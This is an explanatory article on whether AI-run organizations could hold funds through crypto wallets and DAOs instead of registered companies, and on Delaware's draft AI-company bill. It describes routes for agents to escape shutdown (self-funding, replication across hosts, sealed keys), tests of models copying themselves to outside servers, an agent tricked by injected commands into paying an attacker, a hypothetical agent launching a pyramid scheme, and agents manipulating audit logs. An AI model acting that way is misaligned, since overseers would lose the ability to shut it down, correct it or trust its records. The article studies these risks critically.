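# Could an AI-run organization use crypto wallets and DAOs instead of registered companies, and could outsiders still see it?

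## What a company register does, and what wallets, smart contracts and DAOs do instead

A company register is a state's official list of companies, usually with their officers and registered addresses. An organization that wants to own a building, borrow from a bank or sue a customer in its own name normally registers first. Blockchains offer another way to hold money and carry out agreements, and using one doesn't require registering a company. A blockchain is a shared transaction record that many computers keep and no single party can rewrite.

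This matters for artificial intelligence because organizations could be run by AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to plan and take actions through tools, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. An organization is AI-run if AI agents make its day-to-day decisions, whoever formally owns it. In principle, it could keep all its money on a blockchain and appear on no register. How well it could operate that way depends on what registration provides and how much of it the blockchain tools can replace.

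### What registration confers

In the United Kingdom, for example, founders register a company under the *Companies Act 2006* by sending the registrar documents that include a statement of the proposed officers and a statement of who will have significant control. If the documents meet the requirements, the registrar registers the company and issues a certificate with its name, number and date of incorporation. Under section 15 of the Act, the certificate is conclusive evidence that the company is duly registered, so a bank or supplier need not investigate how the founders set it up. Other countries' rules differ in the details.

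From the date of incorporation, a company has legal personality, meaning it can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. The official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* describe it as a legal person distinct from the members who own it and the directors who manage it. If every shareholder sells and every director resigns, the company still holds its lease and bank account.

Limited liability is a separate benefit. Some companies are unlimited, so the certificate has to state whether the company is limited. In a company limited by shares, members can lose what they paid or promised to pay for their shares, but the company's creditors cannot normally claim their personal assets, such as their houses.

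A company must also provide a registered office and, since 2024, a registered email address. The office gives a court, a tax authority or an angry customer somewhere to send papers, and the directors' names are listed, so they know whom to ask for.

### How a private key controls an address

Ethereum, which went live in 2015 and has its own currency, ether, is the most popular blockchain for the kind of programs discussed below. It is permissionless. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, says such systems are open to anyone with internet access, everyone can read the ledger, and identities are typically pseudonymous.

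A user takes part through an address, the public identifier that can receive and hold assets. Behind it is a private key, the secret number that authorizes payments from that address. The developer guide *Ethereum accounts* sets out how the one comes from the other. Software picks a random number of 64 hexadecimal characters (256 bits), and this is the private key, *k*. From it the software calculates a public key, *K*, by multiplying a fixed point *G* on an elliptic curve. It then runs *K* through a hash function, which turns any input into a short code of fixed length, and keeps the end of the result:

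*K* = *k* · *G*

address = last 20 bytes of Keccak-256(*K*)

The calculation is easy in this direction and infeasible in reverse, so the owner can publish the address without giving away the key.

To make a payment, the owner writes a transaction, such as 5 ether from one address to another, and signs it with the private key. Other computers on the network can work out the public key from the signature and check that it matches the sending address, without ever seeing the private key. If it matches and the balance is large enough, the payment can go into the ledger. Snake Charmers' *A Developer's Guide to Ethereum, Pt. 2* compares the private key to a password and the address to a shareable account number, but there is no bank to reset a lost key. NIST lists loss and theft of keys among the common problems of these systems.

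A wallet is the software or device that holds private keys, which let the user move money on the ledger. The name is a little misleading because the money stays on the ledger, not in the wallet. People call a wallet self-hosted when no company holds the keys for the user.

During this procedure, no one checks who or what has the key. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two technologies interact, lists the ability to open accounts and move funds without registration or identification among the features most relevant to AI. An AI agent on a rented server can generate a key as easily as a person can, and creating the account is free.

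### How a smart contract holds and releases funds

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that can hold assets and release them when conditions written in its code are met. It has an address and a balance, like a user's account, but no private key. According to *Introduction to smart contracts*, another page of Ethereum's documentation, no user controls it once it is on the network, and it runs as programmed.

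Take a sale between strangers. The buyer sends 10 ether to a contract. If the buyer later confirms delivery, the code pays the seller, and if 30 days go by without a confirmation, the buyer can take the money back. Neither side has to trust the other, or a lawyer's client account, to hold the 10 ether in the meantime. (Whether the arrangement is also a contract in law is a different matter, and often it is not.)

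Smart contracts have two limitations. First, a contract acts only when a transaction reaches it, so even the refund after 30 days needs someone to request it. Second, a contract has no access to facts outside the ledger, so it relies on an oracle, a service that feeds in outside data. Allen and colleagues point out that an oracle can guarantee that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the website was right. It is therefore much harder to code a contract that pays out when a builder has repaired a roof properly than one that pays out when a price passes some number.

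Besides ether, contracts and addresses can hold tokens, which are digital representations of value or rights on the ledger. Stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar, are important for any organization with ordinary bills. They protect its treasury from swings in the price of ether, but their issuer is usually a company that can freeze the organization's holdings.

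### How a DAO proposal becomes a payment

A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a group or program that governs shared assets through smart contracts, often by token votes. Its treasury consists of the assets in its contracts and addresses. For example, a DAO could use its treasury to pay a security firm 50,000 in stablecoins to check its code.

1. **Proposal.** OpenZeppelin, which publishes ready-made governance contracts, defines a proposal as a bundle of on-chain calls with a readable description attached. Here the bundle holds a single call, an instruction to the stablecoin's contract to transfer 50,000 to the firm's address. Anyone whose voting power exceeds a set threshold can submit it.
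2. **Vote.** After a delay, in which holders can buy tokens or delegate their votes, voting opens. The governance contract looks up how much voting power each address had at a recorded earlier moment and counts accordingly.
3. **Execution.** In many DAOs a successful proposal first goes into a timelock, a contract that, in OpenZeppelin's design, enforces a minimum wait before anything happens. Olympus' *Proposal Lifecycle*, the rulebook of one working DAO, has this arrangement: a proposal passes into the timelock for a grace period, and then a further transaction executes it. At that point the money moves.

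The DAO differs from a company mostly in the last step. After a company's board approves an invoice, an employee still has to pay it and a bank has to process the payment. The DAO's members vote on the payment order itself, so once it passes, no treasurer or banker has to agree. Someone still has to send the final transaction, because contracts cannot start themselves. The code does not check whether voters are human, and it does nothing to ensure that the security firm does the work.

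On-chain tools replace part of what company registration provides. They let an organization hold certain assets and pay them out under fixed rules, and its members can come and go without disturbing the treasury. They do not give it standing to sue, protect its members from creditors, or provide an office where a court can deliver papers. If someone sues an unregistered DAO anyway, how courts respond depends on the law, and the DAO's code cannot settle it.

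### The DAO of 2016

The best-known early DAO was called The DAO. A group around the German start-up Slock.it launched it on Ethereum on 30 April 2016 as a venture fund without managers. Investors sent ether during a 28-day sale and received tokens that would let them vote on which projects to fund. By 21 May the fund was worth more than $150 million and had over 11,000 investors. That month it held nearly 14% of all the ether issued by then.

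It had no employees, board or office, but volunteer curators were supposed to check that projects were legal and that contractors had identified themselves. The founders also set up a registered Swiss company, DAO.Link, to connect it to the ordinary legal world.

Researchers and programmers warned of flaws in the code in May and June, but proposed fixes were still waiting for the members' approval when an attacker exploited one of the flaws on 17 June. The faulty function sent out ether before it updated the record of what the recipient was owed, so a recipient that was itself a program could call the function repeatedly before the record changed. The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the fund and worth some $50 million, into an offshoot of The DAO. Some observers thought this was unethical but valid, because the attacker had done only what the code allowed.

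Luckily for the investors, The DAO's rules required the money to stay in the offshoot for 28 days. No function in the contract could bring it back, so the developers proposed to change Ethereum. Wilcke (2016) published the plan in *To fork or not to fork*. At block 1,920,000, new software would move all the ether in The DAO and its offshoots to a recovery contract, where holders could exchange every 100 DAO tokens for 1 ether. Wilcke wrote that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single body could make this decision, and that a community vote would determine the default setting in Geth, one of the programs that run the network.

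The change, called a "hard fork", took effect on 20 July. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, reported that it had moved about 12 million ether and that roughly 85% of miners, who added new blocks at the time, had adopted it. A few days later Buterin (2016), in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, committed the foundation's resources to the altered chain. A minority refused the change and kept the original chain running as Ethereum Classic, where nobody ever undid the attacker's transfer.

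NIST's *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019) says that nobody can change a published blockchain transaction "under normal operation". July 2016 was an exception, when enough people agreed to reverse the theft from The DAO. They had an unusually strong reason to do so because such a large share of the currency was at stake. Someone with a grievance against a small DAO probably shouldn't expect the same treatment.

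### Three meanings of "autonomous"

People use "autonomous" in three different senses, which has made discussions of AI and DAOs needlessly confusing. The DAO was autonomous in one sense, arguably in a second, and not in the third.

Some DAOs run on a program that nobody can alter. The one named The DAO did, so the flaw in its code was fixed in place too. This is a design choice, and many DAOs use code that can be changed. Tally's *OpenZeppelin Governor*, a guide from a company that runs a voting site, gives the example of Compound, a DAO whose original voting contract could not be changed. Even changing the voting period meant deploying a new contract and handing control to it. In the successor version, token holders can change such settings by an ordinary vote.

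Sometimes it means an AI that decides for itself. The DAO had no such AI, because a smart contract applies a rule without exercising judgment. An AI agent can compare two suppliers, or turn down an offer for reasons that no programmer wrote out in advance. It needs only a wallet key to do this, not a smart contract. Its owner may still be able to retrain it or switch it off at any time.

"Autonomous" sometimes also means that no human is in charge. The DAO had no director, but thousands of people held the votes, so whether it was autonomous in this sense depends on whether a crowd counts as being in charge. A registered company can come closer to this meaning than The DAO did if the human director on file approves whatever an AI agent proposes.

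People worry most about an AI that makes the decisions and runs on infrastructure that nobody can shut down. Allen and colleagues list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI and crypto. They also say that researchers have yet to establish which of these threats are realistic, and that meaningful integration of the two technologies is still at a very early stage.

An AI-run organization can already hold money and pay it out using keys and contracts, so the first question is whether it would need a registered entity at all. The second is whether outsiders could see it if it had none, since anyone can read the ledger, but the ledger lists addresses where a register would list names.

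## The case that an AI-run organization could do without a registered company

People were planning businesses that would run themselves on a blockchain before Ethereum existed, and long before AI agents could do useful work. They called such a business a decentralized autonomous corporation, or DAC. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, a glossary entry in *Internet Policy Review*, traces the term to informal use in forums and chats and dates its wider adoption to 2013, when Daniel Larimer, Stan Larimer and Vitalik Buterin all wrote about it. Larimer (2018) recalled in *Bitcoin and the Three Laws of Robotics* that their articles came out within two weeks of each other in September 2013. Buterin, who later co-founded Ethereum, mainly wanted to remove managers, and doing without a registered company was more of a side effect.

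### Buterin's company without managers

Buterin (2013), in *Bootstrapping A Decentralized Autonomous Corporation*, described a company as "people and contracts all the way down". If a company owns a warehouse, for instance, that means legal agreements let its current directors decide what to do with the warehouse and let its shareholders replace the directors. Industry had spent two centuries replacing manual workers with machines while leaving management alone, and Buterin suggested automating management instead. People would still do the jobs that needed people, but a program would earn the revenue, pay the workers and find computers to run on.

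A program cannot grant its own members limited liability, which Buterin himself called an extra privilege that protects certain people from legal action. Limited liability therefore doesn't fit very well with the view that a company is only people and contracts. If that view were right, and code could do what the contracts do, registering a company would add little.

He also saw that the program has to run on a computer whose owner could switch it off or rewrite it to pay himself. He proposed spreading the core of the program, along with its private key, over many computers. This would have been very slow. He estimated that the work would grow with the cube of the number of computers, which set a practical limit of about 1,000, and he expected outside contractors to do the more complicated thinking.

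Buterin (2013) wrote in *Bootstrapping An Autonomous Decentralized Corporation, Part 2* that, in theory, an economic agent can survive in a market if it can think, hold capital, and sell enough to cover the resources it uses. Bitcoin let programs hold capital, but they still mostly lacked the capacity to think. A program in 2013 could order server space from a supplier its programmer had chosen, but it couldn't adapt if that supplier closed or changed its ordering system. Buterin's only answer was to rely on humans. AI agents are the main reason to take the idea more seriously now. Allen and colleagues, for instance, discuss agents that could read the documentation of an unfamiliar service and write the code to connect to it.

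In *Bootstrapping a Decentralized Autonomous Corporation, Part 3*, Buterin (2013) was fairly selective about where such corporations would be useful. He named natural monopolies (where nobody would be in a position to overcharge), services that break laws or regulations, and services that a network provides more efficiently. His example was Identity Corp, which would issue cryptographic identity documents based on fingerprints, faces or DNA. He concluded that a purely decentralized version was probably impossible and that the best hope was a hybrid with heavy human support. He also noted that legal businesses often show themselves in public because being exposed to prosecution and angry customers gives people a reason to trust them. Earning trust in this way is also a pretty good reason to register a company.

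### Automation at the center

By May 2014 people were using the new terms loosely, so Buterin (2014) tried to define them in *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More*. He described a decentralized organization, or DO, as one in which humans make the decisions under rules that code enforces. A DO might use the legal system to protect its physical property, but he considered this secondary. In a DAO, the program makes the decisions and hires people for whatever it cannot do, an arrangement he called "automation at the center, humans at the edges". A full AI would not need the people either. His definition also requires a DAO to have its own capital, which excludes file-sharing networks like BitTorrent.

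Buterin's definition fits an AI-run organization better than it fits most of today's DAOs, which by this standard are DOs because their token holders decide. Under his test, a large share of the members banding together to steer the organization is a fault in a DAO, but it is how a DO is supposed to work. The DAO of 2016, whose investors voted on which projects to fund, fails the test despite its name. A firm in which AI agents set the prices and pay a human courier to deliver the parcels would pass it more easily.

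He admitted that the line was hard to draw, because whoever controls the information a program acts on can control the program. For example, a DAC's data suppliers might collude to make it treat the transfer of all its money to one address as payment for ten years of computing.

### Agents that hold their own funds

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, have brought the idea up to date. They write about AI systems and not about organizations as such, and they offer their work as an analysis of risks, not as a design to follow. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that obtains and manages the resources it needs to keep running, and that makes plans and carries them out online with no need for people to stay involved. It has four properties:

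- Operational independence: it can carry out tasks without a human overseeing it in real time.
- Resource autonomy: it can obtain, manage and spend enough money or services to keep going without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it does not depend on any one computer system, so no single party can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it can change its behavior, strategies or tools when its environment changes.

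Qu and colleagues arrange these properties in four levels, each of which adds to the one before.

| Level | What the agent has | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Tools, with accounts, computing and means of payment from a human sponsor | The sponsor ends the program or withdraws its access |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Funds of its own, and enough revenue to cover its costs | Whoever hosts it shuts it down, whatever its balance |
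| 3. Replication-persistent | Copies that carry on when one host shuts down | Others remove copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also the ability to revise its own strategies, tools and code | Nothing that a single administrator can do alone |

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue over some period, E[*R*], at least matches its costs:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*(inference) + *C*(tools) + *C*(cloud) + *C*(transactions) + *C*(retries)

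Inference is the cost of running the AI model, and retries are the waste from failed attempts. Qu and colleagues concede that evidence on whether agents can earn this much is still limited.

Level 2 also introduces the wallet. Suppose a programmer builds an agent that sells translations. If customers pay into the programmer's bank account, the agent can spend the money only as long as the programmer and the bank allow it, and when the programmer dies, the bank will need to know who inherits the account. If customers instead send ether to an address whose key the agent holds, the agent can spend it without giving a name. Qu and colleagues write that control over the funds depends on possession of the key, whereas a bank account depends on a verified human identity. An AI agent has no such identity, so it has trouble using banks. They therefore consider a wallet, which nobody can disable at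 the level of the network's own rules, necessary for an agent that operates across borders.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) accepts that an agent needs a sponsoring legal entity before it can use traditional financial services or make binding agreements. But it adds that even a shell company or a trust leaves the agent dependent on human directors or beneficiaries. On this view, registration puts a human, rather than the AI, in charge of the bank account, and that human may later change his mind. This is probably the best argument for doing without a registered company, because it explains why an AI-run organization might avoid registering even where registration is cheap and easy.

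However, whoever holds the key controls the money, so a programmer who keeps a copy of the key can empty the agent's address at any time. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for an agent and its copies. Each copy can have its own wallet, they can all share one with the developer, or each can keep a private wallet and, once its balance passes a threshold, pay part of the surplus into a shared one as a kind of tax. The researchers expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, which makes sense because developers decide what to build. But if all the copies rely on a single shared wallet, the developer can hold them back by withdrawing the money.

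*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) therefore reserves the word "sovereign" for agents whose keys are sealed inside protected hardware, where even the person who set up the agent can't reach them. The agent's autonomy is then built into the infrastructure rather than set by a policy that someone could reverse. But everyone involved has to trust the hardware's maker, and Allen and colleagues caution that attackers may still find a way in.

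The second level in the table includes a large concession, that an agent with a million dollars in its wallet stops working when its host turns off the server. Qu and colleagues respond to such doubts by arguing that control by cloud companies, platforms or governments affects how common self-sovereign agents will be, not whether they can exist. This is reasonable as a warning, because even a few such agents could do a lot of damage. It is much less persuasive as a reason to skip registration, because an organization that wants to stay in business cares how often its suppliers cut it off. The existing examples are also rather fragile. Qu and colleagues mention Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a crypto wallet, and Spore.fun, where agents compete and produce successors, but they say that most such systems depend on a single source of income, usually the sale of joke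 cryptocurrencies.

Qu and colleagues consider giving these agents a limited legal personality, because if an agent harms someone and no human is in charge of it, a court needs a stable target that can hold assets and bear duties. Victims could sue the agent, and courts could fine it or make it carry insurance. Qu and colleagues worry that full personhood would let people hide behind the agent, so they would also keep liable anyone who materially enables it or profits from it. So even if the agent could manage without a legal entity, the people it deals with might want it to have one.

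### The same premise as a warning

Marino and Juels (2025) also think that crypto lets AI agents escape the control of banks, and this alarms them. Their position paper, *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm*, first appeared in July 2025, and they have since revised it. Their argument is based on four properties of blockchains.

The first property is called sovereignty. Ordinary money passes through banks, which have to identify their customers and can freeze accounts or halt payments, while blockchains deliberately have no such control point. Immutability means that nobody can normally reverse a completed payment or delete a smart contract once it is on the network. Pseudonymity means that balances belong to addresses rather than names, which makes it hard to find the owner or even to tell whether an AI is involved. The last property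 is support for trustless transactions, in which a smart contract replaces trust between the parties.

Trustless transactions matter most for an organization without a registered company. A supplier who would normally look up a new customer on the company register can instead check that the money is already locked in a smart contract. Marino and Juels fear that this will help agents recruit criminals, who tend not to trust each other and can't go to court over a broken deal. But it would reassure an honest supplier just as well, at least for goods whose delivery a smart contract can verify.

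In their main scenario, a human tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Nobody can take the contract down, and it may go on attracting victims after the agent has stopped. They also cite real incidents, which are more mundane. An agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 worth of a cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another, AIxbt, sent an attacker $100,000 worth of ether after the attacker sent it malicious commands, which is close to the manipulation Buterin worried about in 2014. These incidents are decent evidence that agents can spend crypto without a human approving each payment, but little evidence about whether an agent could escape its owner's control.

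Marino and Juels also concede that their four properties have gaps. Exchanges can identify customers who convert crypto into ordinary money, some stablecoin issuers can freeze their coins, and Ethereum once undid a theft. They think these gaps would make the harms milder. The gaps also weaken the case for doing without a company, because an organization that keeps its treasury in such stablecoins has less sovereignty than one that keeps it in ether.

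### Automation is not autonomy

Juels also co-edited the survey by Allen and colleagues, which lists as a misconception the claim that a crypto wallet makes an AI agent autonomous. The survey distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. Intelligence autonomy is the ability to act on one's own perception, learning and experience instead of strictly following prewritten rules. Execution autonomy is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. Today's AI agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy but not necessarily any execution autonomy, because an administrator can turn off the servers they run on. People who call smart contracts autonomous usually mean execution autonomy.

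A wallet makes an agent neither more intelligent nor harder to shut down. It does provide automation, because the agent can trade and make payments without waiting for a human to approve them. Qu and colleagues don't really disagree with this, since a funded agent at their second level is still controlled by its host.

Allen and colleagues take the danger of unstoppable autonomous agents seriously. In one set of tests they cite, AI models managed many of the individual steps needed to copy themselves to outside servers but could not complete the whole process, and they had particular trouble with identity verification. Newer models may well do better, but an organization with only a blockchain address would still lack the registration that a company can show at an identity check.

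The survey also points out that software can use ordinary payment systems. Marino and Juels themselves list several products that let agents buy things through existing payment networks or bank accounts, so an AI does not need crypto to spend money.

But these products let an agent pay on behalf of a consumer, so the bank has still identified an account holder and can withdraw its permission. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that some banks have begun to block other companies' agents from customer accounts because they cannot tell what the customer authorized. It proposes more registration, with every AI system registered and tied to an identified legal person. A supporter of the no-company view could take the same report as a reason to avoid banks.

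Crypto therefore adds payment without an identified account holder. Allen and colleagues count avoiding traditional finance's "human-ownership model" among crypto's potential attractions for agents, along with low fees. They also say that blockchain payments can be neutral between humans and AI and resistant to censorship. But they note that crypto is not yet widely used for payments, and they want its advocates to measure these benefits, not just demonstrate that agents can pay this way.

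An AI-run organization can hold crypto assets, and pay anyone who accepts them, without registering a company or naming an owner. None of these critics denies this fairly narrow point. But people still have some control over the organization, because its host can shut it down and anyone else with a copy of its key can take its money. Buterin's claim that thinking and capital are enough also overlooks that a business needs other people who are willing to deal with it, some of whom will want to know whom they can sue.

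## The case that it would register anyway

People who expect an AI-run organization to register think that legal personality and easier access to banking would far outweigh the burden of paperwork.

At Andon Market, a small store that opened in San Francisco in April 2026, an AI agent called Luna decides on stock and prices. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reports that Luna also hires the employees. A store like this needs a lease, insurance and a payroll, and landlords, insurers and tax offices are used to dealing with companies. Locking ether in a smart contract would do little to satisfy any of them.

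Registration isn't expensive either. Spotlight Delaware, a local news outlet, reports that Delaware collects more than $2 billion a year in taxes and fees from more than 2 million companies. The average is about $1,000 per company, but large corporations pay far more, so most small companies pay less.

In the simplest arrangement, which needs no new law, a human owns an ordinary company and lets an AI agent make its decisions. The owner can overrule the agent, and *The Agent Economy* objects to this dependence on humans. But a developer who built the agent to make money probably doesn't mind having this control.

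### Agents that fill in the forms

In mid-2025 Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thought the "human touches" in the state's rules would probably prevent an AI from starting a limited liability company (LLC), according to Government Technology's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*.

Less than a year later, a financial firm called Meow was selling this as a service. Arvanaghi (2026), in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*, announced that a customer's AI agent could form an LLC or a corporation in any US state, open a bank account for it and send its first invoice in one conversation. By default, the agent cannot move money on its own. The customer sets the payment limits and completes sensitive steps through a separate link. The service makes registration very easy for an AI-run organization with a human owner, but it doesn't help an organization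 that has no human owner.

ClawBank, which builds financial tools for AI agents, claimed on X on 1 May 2026 that its agent Manfred had formed a company without direct instruction, and cited a registration for Aineko LLC in Ohio, JBizNews reported. TodayOnChain's *AI agent forms its own company, gets ready to trade crypto*, a summary of a report by the crypto news site CoinDesk, adds that Manfred obtained an employer identification number (EIN) from the IRS, the US tax agency, and also an insured bank account and a crypto wallet. Justice Conder, the developer behind ClawBank, said that, to the company's knowledge, no AI agent had formed its own corporation before.

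A state registration is a public record, but it would show only that Aineko LLC exists. Outsiders have only Conder's and ClawBank's word for the bank account and the wallet, and da Costa's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* reports Manfred's achievements as claims. The most interesting claim is that nobody told Manfred to do it, which outsiders cannot check without seeing the instructions Conder gave it.

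The EIN is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it is a tax number and getting one does not create a company. According to Claw Times, an anonymous website, Manfred filled in the online form and had its number within seconds. But since 2019 the IRS has required applicants other than government bodies to name an individual as the "responsible party", meaning the human who ultimately owns or controls the organization. Manfred doesn't qualify, so the form presumably named somebody else. Most likely, software completed the paperwork for a company with a human on file, which is roughly the service Meow sells.

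### Bayern's company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, thinks a company doesn't need a human at all. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), he started from the same observation as people who would skip registration, that Bitcoin lets software control money without a bank. He imagined a program that manages a network of vending machines and keeps the revenue. But he concluded that a legal entity would be useful to such a program, and he proposed an LLC with no members.

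Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the method in four steps:

1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement, the contract that governs it, under which the LLC will act as a particular piece of software determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC any equipment and intellectual property that the software depends on.
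4. The founder withdraws, and the LLC has no members left.

For the second step, Bayern (2016) argued in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to any observable state of an algorithm. For example, a contract can oblige a company to pay more rent when a price index passes 120. In the same way, an operating agreement can oblige an LLC to sign a lease when a program's output is "accept". The law doesn't have to recognize the program as a legal person, because the LLC already is one and the program's output counts as the LLC's decision.

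Bayern claims only the practical side of legal personality, not constitutional rights. The program running the LLC could be quite simple. If someone sued the LLC and nobody answered, it would lose by default, so he suggests having a lawyer on retainer from the start. Regulators could still act against the LLC, and the state could sue to dissolve it.

### Would the courts allow it?

The main legal objection is to the fourth step. Matthew Scherer, another legal scholar, argued that courts would not let an LLC carry on after its only member had left, even if the wording of the statutes seemed to permit it, because that would violate their intent and structure. Under the uniform act that many states have used as a model, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. But the act's list of rules that an operating agreement may not change omits this one, which is the kind of opening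 Bayern relies on.

Bayern replies that single-member companies also once looked like a loophole, and that nobody questions them now. He also offers two ways around the objection. In the first, the founder sets up two LLCs, gives each an agreement that puts software in charge, makes each a member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Each LLC is then the other's only member, so neither has a human member. US corporate statutes stop shares held in this circular way from voting, but typical LLC statutes have no such rule, and the LLCs would not need to vote anyway.

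The other way is to keep human members but take away their power. A company could, for instance, have thousands of members and an operating agreement that lets them act only if they all agree. Bayern (2019), writing on a University of Oxford law blog, asked whether this is any different from having no members. A court that wanted to ban companies without human control would have trouble deciding which deadlocked companies to include.

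Bayern also thinks one permissive state would be enough. Under the internal affairs doctrine, US courts apply the law of the state where a company is organized to questions about how it governs itself, so an LLC that is valid there could probably operate elsewhere. In Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), he said such companies already work under current law and would be very hard to prevent, though he admitted everything in law is open to dispute.

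Bayern's argument for these workarounds seems stronger than his argument for the memberless LLC itself, and he notes that Scherer appears to accept that software could run an LLC in practice. But the doctrine only determines whose rules govern the company, and doesn't require a bank to open an account for a customer with no human owner.

Lynn LoPucki, also a law professor, largely accepted Bayern's reading of the law but was alarmed by it. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that control of a legal entity would give an algorithm an identity, so it could do business and build up wealth without revealing that no human was in charge. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. They also compete for registrations, so a state that tightened its rules would lose companies to more lenient states. He expected these entities to prosper first in crime and other antisocial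 activities, and he warned that the survival of the human race might depend on rejecting Bayern's premises.

LoPucki's argument gives an AI with something to hide a reason to register. A registered LLC looks like millions of others, while a supplier who gets an offer from a bare blockchain address knows something is unusual.

### What Delaware's draft bill would require

Several US states already recognize organizations that people govern through blockchain software. Delaware is considering a company whose legally recognized manager is an AI agent. A draft bill dated 2 June, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create this artificial intelligence company, or AIC. According to Quinn, nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November. Delaware Public Media reports in *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence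 Companies* (2026) that the state's AI Commission still had questions about it. In *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), the Canadian law firm Fasken says it expects the bill to wait until the legislature returns in January 2027.

An AIC would have legal personality and could pursue any lawful purpose except banking. It would have exactly one member, who would appoint the AI agent as manager. If the agent dropped out, the member would have to run the business until a replacement took over. The draft lets either a human or an ordinary Delaware company be the member, but only organizations can apply to the pilot program.

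These rules close both of Bayern's main routes. An AIC with no member dissolves, whatever its operating agreement says, and one AIC cannot be the member of another. (An ordinary LLC can be the member, so in theory his method could still work one level up.)

The AIC would also have to be "adequately capitalized". Besides being able to pay its debts as they fall due and having enough capital for its line of business, it would have to pass two tests based on a minimum amount, *M*, which the Secretary of State would set:

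total assets > total liabilities + *M*

cash and cash equivalents ≥ *M*

If *M* were $100,000 and the AIC owed $400,000, it would need more than $500,000 in assets, at least $100,000 of it in cash or equivalents. The draft defines cash as money, currency or an unrestricted balance in a deposit account, and cash equivalents as certain short-term securities. It doesn't mention crypto, so an AIC that kept its whole treasury in ether would probably fail the cash requirement, and one that kept it in stablecoins might too. Yet when the investor Mark Cuban called in April for a state to let people form companies with an AI agent and a stablecoin, Governor Matt Meyer answered "On it!" and linked to the Delaware initiative.

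In return, the member would have limited liability. The member would lose this protection if it used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or let the AIC do business that the member knew or should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. The member would also have to keep adding capital as needed, and creditors could enforce that duty. Read literally, that duty could undo much of the protection, because a large court judgment would leave the AIC short of capital and oblige the member to pay in more. The drafters presumably don't want that result, since John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield was the incentive to take part.

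The other safeguards are mostly about supervision:

- **Records.** The agent must document every action it takes in a signed record, which the bill's sponsors call a log. The member must keep records of the test for at least two years after it ends.
- **Disclosure.** Before dealing with another organization, the AIC must give it the member's name and contact details, the registration number and the date the test will end. It must also explain the liability shield, state that Delaware does not endorse the test, and tell the other side where to complain. It cannot test its services on individual consumers.
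- **Termination.** The applicant must swear that it has the technical and operational ability to terminate the agent when the test ends, or earlier if officials suspend it.
- **Time limits.** The pilot, which the draft calls a regulatory sandbox, would last 30 months, and each test could take up to 24. The annual tax would be $1,000.

Outsiders can read the certificate that creates the AIC, which is a public record and names the member. They can also tell from the letters "AIC" in the company's name that an AI runs it. But the application and any reports to the officials in charge would be exempt from public records requests, which Quinn identifies as a transparency problem.

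The agent also writes the record of its own actions, which is an obvious weakness. Fasken points to recent incidents in which AI agents manipulated records and audit logs, and asks how anyone can verify compliance if the agent can influence the evidence. State Representative Krista Griffith told Delaware Public Media that an attorney would review the logs, and Fasken describes limits built into the AI that it must check before it acts, but the June text includes neither safeguard.

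### The argument that AI would otherwise go offshore

Patibanda-Sanchez announced the proposal in July with John Nay, the founder of Norm Ai, which sells AI compliance software. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that a ban on AI-run companies would probably fail and that a legal form for an AI gives courts a defined target for damages. If the United States doesn't offer such a form, they expect the activity to move offshore and "onto anonymous infrastructure beyond the reach of any court".

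Both of them have an interest in the plan. Their article describes a public-private partnership "led by Norm Ai", and The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objects that its co-authors are the official who would run the program and the founder of a firm that helped design it. Delaware Public Media found that the state paid Norm Ai's legal entity $10,000 for consulting in September. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* reports that the Delaware Department of State declined to say whether the state was paying the firm. The $10,000 is a small sum, and Nay does not sit on the subcommittee that worked on the bill, but Norm Ai sells AI compliance software and could gain a lot more if AICs became common. The state also wants the fees, and Patibanda-Sanchez has called a new type of company potentially "a huge benefit to our state's revenues".

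Most of the criticism is about liability. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects "an overly generous liability shield", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. State Representative Frank Burns thinks it will encourage people to use riskier models. James Comer, who chairs the US House oversight committee, wrote to the governor in October that the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless actions. Patibanda-Sanchez answers that the aim is to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability.

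Courts often need to know what a company's people knew or intended, but an AIC may have no people. The draft tries to address this gap by presuming that the agent knows whatever it can derive from its training and intends the foreseeable consequences of its acts. Fasken thinks it is uncertain how these presumptions would work in practice.

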